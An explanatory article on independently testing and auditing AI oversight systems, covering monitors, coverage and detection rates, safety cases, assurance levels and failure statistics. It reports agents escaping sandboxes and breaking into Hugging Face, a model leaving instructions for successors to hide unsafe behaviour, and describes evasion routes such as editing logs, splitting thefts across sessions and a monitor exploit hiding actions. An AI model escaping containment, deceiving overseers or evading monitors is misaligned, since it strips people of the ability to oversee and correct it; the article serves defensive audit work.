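# Independent Testing and Audit of AI Oversight Systems

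## What an AI oversight system is, and what it means to test and audit one

An AI oversight system is the combination of software, written procedures and people that a developer uses to monitor, limit, review and stop its own AI systems. Some researchers call it a control architecture. It now mostly oversees agents, which are language models that a company has connected to tools so that they can write code, search files and run experiments for hours without a person typing instructions. A developer that runs thousands of agents on its own network gives them nearly as much access as an employee has. The oversight system is meant to catch the rare cases when an agent uses that access to do harm.

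Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would do so. Developers publish figures about their oversight systems voluntarily, each using its own measures, and outsiders have mostly had to take those figures on trust. Banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses raise the same kind of doubt, and the usual answer is to send in inspectors.

### The parts of an oversight system

An oversight system starts by limiting what an agent can access, because actions the agent cannot take do not need to be detected. Permissions determine which files, passwords and computing resources it can use. A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment that is meant to keep the agent's activity away from everything else, but it can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox during an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Embedded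 Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites that incident among others as evidence of weak containment. It proposes that outside assessors check what restrictions a developer places on its agents and whether the agents can get around them.

Behind the limits stands the monitor, the automated part of the system, often an AI model itself. It examines an agent's actions or written reasoning and flags whatever looks suspicious. Some monitors block an action before it happens, while others read the record of a session afterwards. Blocking has a weakness that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out: these monitors generally stop one action at a time, and the agent can go on looking for a way round. (Their report comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for covert misbehaviour.)

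Three figures measure how well an oversight system monitors agents. Coverage is the share of agents' activity that the system monitors. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions within coverage that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Coverage and detection are easily confused, but a developer can truthfully report an excellent detection rate for a monitor that covers only half its agents. Published claims about coverage are qualified. Anthropic's assessment applies to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" deployment settings.

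Human reviewers ordinarily see only what the monitor and other automated stages pass on to them, which is a very small share of the total. According to Pistillo and colleagues' reading of company reports, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. After automated filtering and AI-written summaries narrow these down, staff read about 50, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding runs were sent for review.

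Someone must then be able to stop the agent by killing the run, withdrawing its credentials or pausing the model everywhere. This can be slow even when detection is quick. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to kill the run.

The last part of the system is the logs, which record what each agent did. Everyone who checks the system later depends on them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists access to logs, along with documentation and traceable data, among the conditions that make outside scrutiny possible. However, an agent with enough permissions might alter the record of its own conduct. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden built a formal model of this problem in October 2026, which Market Business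 News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* summarises. In the model, infrequent random checks can deter every type of agent, provided that evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent does not know in advance which actions will be checked, and the penalties are strong enough. More checking also gives the agents that still break the rules a stronger reason to cover their tracks, so a falling detection rate among them does not necessarily mean that the problem has gone away. The model is theoretical and does not draw on measurements of real agents, but it still gives good reason to keep the logs where the agent cannot write to them.

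### Why developers watch their own agents

One reason is that AI agents produce more work than any staff could read. According to company figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and by November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

Developers also cannot promise that the agents will behave. No training method reliably gives a model the goals its developers intended, and models have become better at recognising tests and acting differently in them. Good results before release are therefore limited evidence of how a model will behave in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks, which then failed in ways that the pre-deployment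 evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole run instead of single steps, and then restored limited access. It explained that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

Internal agents write research code, prepare training data and help to evaluate other models. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a misaligned agent could corrupt the training or evaluation of its successor, which could then do the same with more skill, and so on. They are arguing for regulation, and this cycle is a projection with no observed example. The break-ins of 2026 give a developer a plainer motive to oversee its agents. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

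### Test, evaluation, audit and certification

People use these words almost interchangeably, and a developer can benefit from the confusion, because "tested" sounds a good deal like "audited".

A test is a single procedure with a known right answer. For example, an engineer plants a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) in code that an agent has written, passes the code to the monitor and notes whether the monitor flags it. The US Transportation Security Administration applies the same principle to airport security by projecting fictitious weapons onto live X-ray images and measuring how often screeners spot them.

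*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" as a broader term for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true. For example, measuring how well a monitor spots sabotage is evaluation, while checking the claim "Our monitor reads every session on the main platform" is verification, which requires access to the platform.

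An audit is a check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, carried out by an independent party with access to non-public information. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, relays the view that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, an AI audit should come as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. That requires agreed standards. Without them, the auditor has to weigh many factors, and readers can learn little from the result unless the auditor also discloses the audit's scope and method. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing cannot do much until there are meaningful safety standards to audit against.

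Certification goes further, with a recognised body declaring that a product or an organisation meets a fixed set of requirements. A buyer can then rely on the certificate without reading the report, but won't see any doubts the report contained. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, an independent organisation designated by a member state (a "notified body") examines the technical documentation and development process of certain high-risk products, including biometric systems, before they go on the market. An internal oversight system never goes on the market, so this kind of certificate may not cover it.

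It also matters who does the checking. In a first-party check, the developer examines itself. A second party has a stake in the result, usually as a customer. For example, a bank might inspect a supplier's agent before giving it access to accounts. A third party is independent of both the seller and the buyer. NTIA saw considerable value in self-assessment, since insiders have the relevant material and their methods were more mature than those of outsiders. But insiders may be more forgiving, and they often don't share the results. Industry commenters replied that requiring firms to publish their findings would only make them look less hard for problems. That is a fair point about self-assessment, and also a good reason not to rely on it alone.

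Real arrangements do not always fit one category. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal resources, including its monitoring systems. One of them, Goodfire, will publish its findings, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Although Goodfire is a separate organisation, much of its work sounds like help with a first-party check.

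### How much confidence an audit supports

Financial auditors state how much confidence their work supports, using two standard grades. Limited assurance typically goes with a review of interim accounts. The accountant questions management, looks for figures that do not fit together, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to a reader. A full annual audit aims for reasonable assurance, which is a high degree of confidence but not certainty. The auditor tests transactions and controls, gets evidence from outside the company, such as confirmations from its bank, and gives a positive opinion that the accounts present a fair picture.

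The distinction applies rather well to AI. "We found no evidence that the monitor fails" is a limited-assurance statement, and an auditor could truthfully make it after barely looking for failures.

Brundage and colleagues extend the idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost and readiness estimates date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can see | What it takes on trust | Readiness |
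|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several model versions through an external interface, with safety filters on or off; the models' written reasoning; a little internal information | Most of what the company says about itself | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; incident information; staff interviews; the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
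| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside the models; training data; any system, process or decision | That the continuous monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or a way to break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

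The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, though elsewhere it softens this slightly for AAL-3, calling it "at least" very difficult. It recommends AAL-1 as a floor for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is a low floor, and the paper says some other fields would not call it an audit.

The biggest step on the scale is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, and it concerns deception. An auditor at the two lower levels can catch mistakes, sloppiness and gaps between policy and practice, but is unlikely to catch a company that sets out to mislead. If the paper is right that AAL-3 is not yet feasible, any audit available for now has to assume that the developer is basically honest, which is most of what a sceptical outsider doubts. Real evaluations also don't always fit one level. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that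 evaluates AI models, placed one of its staff inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator. The work took three weeks, about the length of an AAL-1 audit, but included access to internal monitoring systems, which AAL-1 does not.

More access does not help much if the auditor examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is true of one component but misleading about the company. For example, a monitor may do very well on a developer's best-known coding agent while another internal tool with wider permissions runs unmonitored, or an engineer may relax a flagging threshold the week after the auditor leaves. Parts that each pass their own test can also fail when they work together, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as a whole as the main object of study.

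### A running example

A hypothetical developer's agents run one million sessions a month. A session is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. About ten of these sessions are harmful. For example, an agent might copy passwords it doesn't need or secretly sabotage a safety test. A monitor reads the sessions and passes the suspicious ones to reviewers, who can have an agent stopped.

The rate of ten harmful sessions in a million, or one in 100,000, is assumed. A real developer can only guess at this rate because it doesn't know how many harmful sessions it has missed.

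The example is small by current standards. If Pistillo and colleagues' estimate is correct, Anthropic's agents produce a few hundred times as many transcripts. Anthropic's rates can still be applied to it. If the monitor flagged one or two sessions per thousand, as Anthropic's does, it would raise 1,000 to 2,000 flags a month. Even if those included all ten harmful sessions, at least 99% of the flags would be false alarms. A team that read 50 flags a week would read about 200 a month and leave the rest. A team that read the same fraction as Anthropic's staff, about one in 2,000, would read at most one a month, and whether it saw a harmful session would depend on which flag the automated filtering passed on.

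Suppose that this developer now announces that its oversight system works. What would it have to show, and to whom would that be convincing?

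## The claims a complete test has to establish

The hypothetical developer's announcement contains several claims and could be false in at least eight ways. The monitor might never receive the harmful session, or might receive it and not flag it. A reviewer might dismiss the flag, or might recognise the danger but stop the agent an hour too late. The system might do all of this well in a test but fail against an agent that tries to evade it. It might also rely on logs that the agent has edited or procedures that staff no longer follow, or it might have changed since the test.

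Each possibility gives a separately testable sub-claim. The developer and the tester should agree beforehand on what result would count against each one, because almost any result looks acceptable to someone who sets the standard after seeing it. Here are the eight sub-claims, applied to the running example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
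| Coverage: the monitor reads every session that could do serious harm | The auditor counts sessions from computing bills and login records, and the monitor's own count matches, at about a million | An internal tool with access to passwords ran 30,000 sessions that never reached the monitor |
| Detection: the monitor flags nearly all harmful sessions without swamping the reviewers | Testers hide known thefts and sabotage among ordinary sessions; the monitor flags nearly all of them and still raises only 1,000 to 2,000 flags a month | The monitor catches copied passwords but misses most sabotaged safety tests |
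| Response before harm: staff or software stop the agent in time | In unannounced drills, the stop comes sooner than an agent could do the damage | An agent in a drill sends the passwords to an outside server within four minutes, and the stop comes after forty |
| Performance under deliberate pressure | A skilled team that knows how the monitor works, and has a strong model to help, spends weeks attacking it and rarely succeeds | The team splits one theft across five sessions, none of which looks suspicious |
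| Sound logs | Testers carry out a list of known actions and find every one in the logs, which sit where no agent can write | An agent with ordinary permissions deletes a line from its own record |
| Competent reviewers | Reviewers working at their normal pace recognise planted harmful transcripts among the 200 or so they read each month | Reviewers pass planted transcripts whenever the AI-written summary calls them harmless |
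| Operation as documented | On dates that the auditor picks without notice, the settings, staffing and records match the written procedure | The procedure promises a reviewer on call at all hours, but nobody was on call for three weekends |
| Continued validity after changes | The developer repeats the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, the monitor or the agents' permissions | The test results describe a model that the developer replaced two months ago |

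Coverage, detection, review and response form a chain, so their failures compound. Suppose that the monitor covers 90% of harmful sessions and flags 90% of those, that reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged ones, and that staff stop 90% of these in time. The developer would then stop only about 66% of harmful sessions (0.9⁴), and three or four of the ten each month would get through. Even that estimate is optimistic because it is based on reviewers reading every flag, whereas the team in the example reads about 200 out of 1,000 to 2,000. If automated filtering chose among the flags no better than chance, the developer would stop about one harmful session a month, and raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would hardly change that.

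Deliberate pressure, logs, documented procedures and later changes determine whether the figures for the chain are credible. These issues arose when METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the tests, so the findings describe the system as it was up to 21 July.

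Response times need particular care because a company can choose when to start measuring them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rules, under which the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore run for about an hour after a concern surfaces without anyone missing a target. In November OpenAI announced a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That figure excludes the time people spend deciding whether to give the order.

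OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is good evidence about this known attack but weaker evidence about future ones, because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and recorded agents cannot adapt to a new monitor.

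### How a safety case fits the claims together

Showing that the system is safe requires evidence for each of the eight sub-claims, plus an argument that the eight are enough and that each piece of evidence supports what the developer says it supports. Engineers in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power make this argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. A safety case for coding agents on a closed network therefore does not cover the same agents once they have access to the internet.

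A safety case argues for a top claim, which must be specific enough to argue for. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends describing the system and its setting, then replacing a vague claim like "Our AI won't cause a catastrophe" with particular outcomes that must not happen, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer also has to justify its assumptions about the setting, for instance that business customers will obey the terms of service. In the running example, the top claim might be that the oversight system would stop any internal agent before it could send passwords out of the network.

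The argument and the evidence come below the claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the sub-claims together would make the top claim true. Each piece of evidence, such as a test result, log or drill time, is attached to the sub-claim it supports.

A defeater is a specific reason why one of these steps might be false. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor has a high detection rate because it flagged 96 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. A critic might contradict the claim directly by producing several real acts of sabotage that the monitor missed. Or she might accept the 96 but show that the planted sabotage was far clumsier than anything a capable agent would attempt, in which case the result has little bearing on real sabotage. She might also discover that the monitor's engineers had practised on the same 100 sessions, which would make the evidence worthless. A developer writing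 a good safety case looks for objections like these, answers the ones it can, and states the rest openly.

AI safety cases are a recent idea, and early examples were tentative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did not expect its 2024 sketches to support high confidence and used them to identify what was still unknown. Anthropic wrote safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and undermine its own monitoring.

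### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can have every one of these parts and still be useless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades. Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified the danger but didn't.

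Haddon-Cave blamed the flaws in the Nimrod's safety case on a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. The people who prepared the case treated it as paperwork to document a conclusion they had already reached. By his account, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified without making this plain to its customer. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

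An AI developer could make the same mistake with better-looking numbers. Suppose the monitor in the running example flags six of the ten harmful sessions in a month. If the developer assumes that its agents are basically harmless, it will count every unflagged session as harmless and report that the monitor caught six out of six. That result depends on the assumption that the agents are safe, so it isn't independent evidence that they are.

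Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would focus on the danger. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly recommends that AI companies publish a report compiling the evidence on how much catastrophic risk they pose now and in the near future. It warns that publishing safety cases alone would be bad for public understanding. Asking someone to argue for safety in effect gives them the conclusion in advance. A new title won't change anyone's incentives by itself, but someone asked to estimate the risk can conclude that it is too high.

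### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in late September 2026, days after an agent in training had bypassed the company's internet restrictions. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards good results. They do not cover the model's later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines would not cover the million working sessions in the running example.

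For training, the guidelines closely match several rows of the table. OpenAI recommends live monitoring that misses few harmful actions, logs in write-once storage, and alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. It also recommends using checkpoints, saved intermediate versions of the models in training, to attack its own sandboxes. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and that several senior managers, any of whom can veto the run, should review each safety case.

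The best protection against a Nimrod-style case is the item "dissents (pre-mortems)" in the outline that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In a pre-mortem, staff imagine that the project has already failed and explain why, which is a practical way to collect defeaters. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a large improvement but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, since the people OpenAI names are the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He wants an attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. Blocked attempts would be useful evidence because they can reveal what an agent was trying to do before anyone gets hurt.

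OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company conducts these reviews of its own work. Adding an outside reviewer helps only if that reviewer checks the evidence, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case illustrates.

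### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research is one of the four organisations that signed assessment agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, and its pilot is organised around claims. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They are to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which the parties call subversion, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. The description that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces lists four claims for Apollo to assess in two stages:

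1. Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring subversion out.
3. No model has attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The claim about training reflects Apollo Research's separate argument that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess whether it is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine how the model behaved during training, what it was rewarded for and how the developer reacted to warning signs.

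Other claims depend on the claim about detectable reasoning. Finding no attempts in the records of internal use is informative only if an attempt would have shown up there. If models can hide their reasoning, the clean record means very little. A model that can do this during real work may also be able to behave well in a red-teaming exercise, so one weakness could undermine three of the four claims. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single blind spot defeats several layers of protection at once. A report that found support for all four claims would therefore seem to offer four separate pieces of evidence, even though much of that evidence depended on the claim about detectable reasoning.

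Red-teamers also need evidence that their tests would catch a misaligned model. Redwood Research describes two ways to get it. Testers can check whether the model is capable of fooling the test, or they can plant misbehaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it. Redwood considers current evidence of both types weak. Until it improves, testers who find no subversion can't rule out that their tests missed it.

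The parties will also need a strict definition of subversion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already published a finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This could be called subversion, or a bad habit the model picked up from poorly designed rewards. It is a defeater for the claim about incentives only if the definition counts it as subversion.

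Even if all four claims were confirmed, about half of the table would still be blank. The claims do not address how fast OpenAI stops an agent, how good its reviewers' judgment is, whether staff follow the written procedures, or whether the findings will still hold for the next model. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and there are conditions on what it may publish. OpenAI has provisionally agreed with METR on a separate assessment of the monitors, which may fill part of the gap.

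### Whether developers' claims are precise enough to check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, says she thinks it is too early to talk about verification because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor could confirm every claim and still miss the main danger.

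She wants outsiders to produce new evidence instead. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, find inventive ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Competing companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which they cannot do when an evaluator examines a company and reports only an overall verdict.

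OpenAI argues that evaluation reports are most useful when they specify which claim the evaluation was meant to test, because an agent's results depend heavily on its tools and surroundings. Apollo's pilot suggests that if the developer hasn't published a precise claim, the assessor and developer can agree on the wording before the work begins. Agreeing beforehand also makes bad results harder to explain away. If a developer has accepted in writing that one unmonitored tool would refute its coverage claim, it cannot call the tool a minor exception when an auditor finds it.

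Some of what developers now publish is precise enough to check. OpenAI says that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and a single unmonitored deployment would prove it wrong. Anyone with access could test the 35-second stop by timing it. Cotra's objection is weaker for engineering claims like these than for claims about what a model would do if it had the chance. I think she is right about the claim "Training gave the models no incentive for subversion", because nobody has an agreed way to measure such an incentive. "High recall", the standard that OpenAI's guidelines set for monitoring, also means little without a number and a set of test cases.

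Even a precise claim may be impossible for outsiders to check. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before building systems beyond agreed levels of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. To measure capability, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. It has published perplexity figures for its own models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, notes that these figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

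Making a claim more precise can also make it less important. "The monitor flagged 96 of these 100 planted sessions" is easy to verify, but governments and the public care about the sessions that nobody planted. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to ensure results reveal much beyond the settings in which evaluators test a model. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues likewise warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that findings about an agent in the laboratory may not carry over to its use in a real organisation. A developer that chooses the claims will be tempted to pick narrow ones that it expects to pass. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to" claims about safety. The definition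 does not mention refuting those claims, though OpenAI also says the assessments protect against blind spots.

So an audit that works from claims still needs some of the open-ended search Cotra is asking for, because that search can uncover a failure nobody thought to write a claim about. The developer can then turn the failure into a new claim with its own test. For example, METR and Redwood's exploit could become a permanent check on coverage.

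### Declaring the assumptions

A claim narrow enough to test always needs assumptions to connect it to the broad claim people care about. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and defend those assumptions. They name three assumptions that evaluations of AI models commonly rely on, and each has a counterpart in tests of an oversight system.

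One claim is comprehensive threat modelling, meaning that the developer has thought of all the important ways things could go wrong. In the running example, a developer that tests only for stolen passwords and sabotaged safety tests is assuming that its agents won't do something else, such as quietly corrupting training data. Another is the validity of proxy tasks, which means that success on a stand-in task, such as catching planted sabotage, predicts success on the real one, catching real sabotage. The third is adequate elicitation, which means that the testers drew out everything the model can do. If an agent made only a half-hearted attempt to evade the monitor, its failure shows very little about what would happen if it tried properly.

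Barnett and Thiergart believe that many such assumptions cannot currently be justified well. They want regulators to halt AI development if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if a developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions. The second condition is the controversial one, but it makes the company that creates the risk bear the consequences of ignorance. Without it, people usually accept unstated assumptions as true, and the developer has little reason to examine them.

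On the other hand, if many of the assumptions lack a good defence today, the rule would stop a lot of work at once, and someone would have to decide what counts as adequate. Nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete. A regulator who required such proof could never let anything proceed, so the standard would have to be something like a serious search by people with an incentive to find threats the developer had missed.

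Halting is possible in practice. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. Barnett and Thiergart's rule would apply earlier, before any agent had escaped. The developer in the running example would have to explain why it believes that real sabotage looks like the sabotage it planted, and stop if it had no good answer.

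## What passed tests can prove about rare failures

The developer in the running example could reply to its critics that the monitor passed every test, but that would not show that the monitor misses almost nothing. Suppose testers hid 300 harmful sessions among ordinary ones and the monitor flagged all 300. A monitor that misses one harmful session in 200 on average would pass the same test more than a fifth of the time.

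### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the monitor misses a harmful session. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run rules out large values of p, because a monitor with a high miss rate would hardly ever produce one. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the largest miss rate that remains plausible is the one that solves

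(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true miss rate were 3/n or higher, at most about one test in twenty would have no misses. The 95% is not the probability that this particular monitor is good, which also depends on what people had reason to believe about it before the test.

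| Harmful sessions caught without a miss | Miss rate this supports | Time needed to collect them at ten real ones a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Under 5% | 6 months |
| 300 | Under 1% | 2½ years |
| 3,000 | Under 1 in 1,000 | 25 years |
| 30,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | 250 years |

No developer can wait that long, so nearly all the evidence about detection has to come from planted sessions. Even one miss raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so 299 catches out of 300 support only the claim that the miss rate is under 1.6%. With 96 catches out of 100, as in the earlier example, the miss rate could be as high as about 9%.

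The rule applies to the agents as well as the monitor. If testers watched 30,000 agent sessions and found nothing harmful, they could say that fewer than one session in 10,000 is harmful. A million sessions a month could still include up to 100 harmful ones, ten times as many as the running example assumes.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Of the million sessions in a month, ten are harmful, and the monitor flags nine or ten of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000 harmless sessions. Fewer than one in 100 flagged sessions is therefore harmful.

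The cause is the base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful, which is only one in 100,000 here. At the current false alarm rate, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Better detection would hardly help, since even a perfect detection rate would add only one correct flag every two months. For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

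Accuracy, the share of sessions that a monitor classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. This monitor makes about 1,000 mistakes a month. Switching it off would reduce that to ten, one for each harmful session, and raise its accuracy from 99.9% to 99.999%.

Self-driving cars have similar monitors, which determine whether to override the car's planned movement. Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that ROC curves, which plot detection rates against false alarm rates, can mislead when one class of event is much rarer than the other. A rate of 0.1% looks negligible on such a chart.

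They are mainly concerned about logs that record failures without saying which kind they were. In their made-up example, a car's monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. A log that listed only "four failures" could equally describe four misses, which would be far more dangerous. They find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data, even when trying to use it cautiously.

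Interventions also make the record harder to interpret. If a monitor brakes a vehicle and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. When a monitor blocks an agent, someone has to work out what the agent would have done next before counting the block as a true or false alarm. An auditor should ask how the developer makes that judgment, because the reported rates of true and false alarms both depend on it.

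### When layers share a blind spot

A developer might add a second monitor. If staff act only when both monitors flag a session, there will be fewer false alarms but more misses. If they act when either one does, there will be fewer misses, but false alarms could double to about 2,000 a month.

Suppose each monitor in the second arrangement misses 5% of harmful sessions. If the misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful sessions get past both monitors (0.05 × 0.05). But if a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a rare file format that neither can read, both monitors miss all of those sessions, which are 0.5% of the harmful total. Each monitor misses another 4.5% independently, and these misses overlap in about 0.2% of harmful sessions (0.045²). The joint miss rate is then about 0.7%, nearly three times the rate for independent monitors.

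At ten harmful sessions a month, that means one undetected session about every 14 months instead of every 40. A third monitor with the same blind spot would barely help. Three independent monitors would miss about one harmful session in 8,000, but these three would still miss about one in 200, because adding monitors with the same blind spot can't reduce the 0.5% of harmful sessions that they all miss.

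Engineers once hoped that separate development would prevent common-cause failures in software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310 airliner. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

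Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests, using a separate, heavily tested program to supply the right answers.

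Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 tests, a figure derived from the statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

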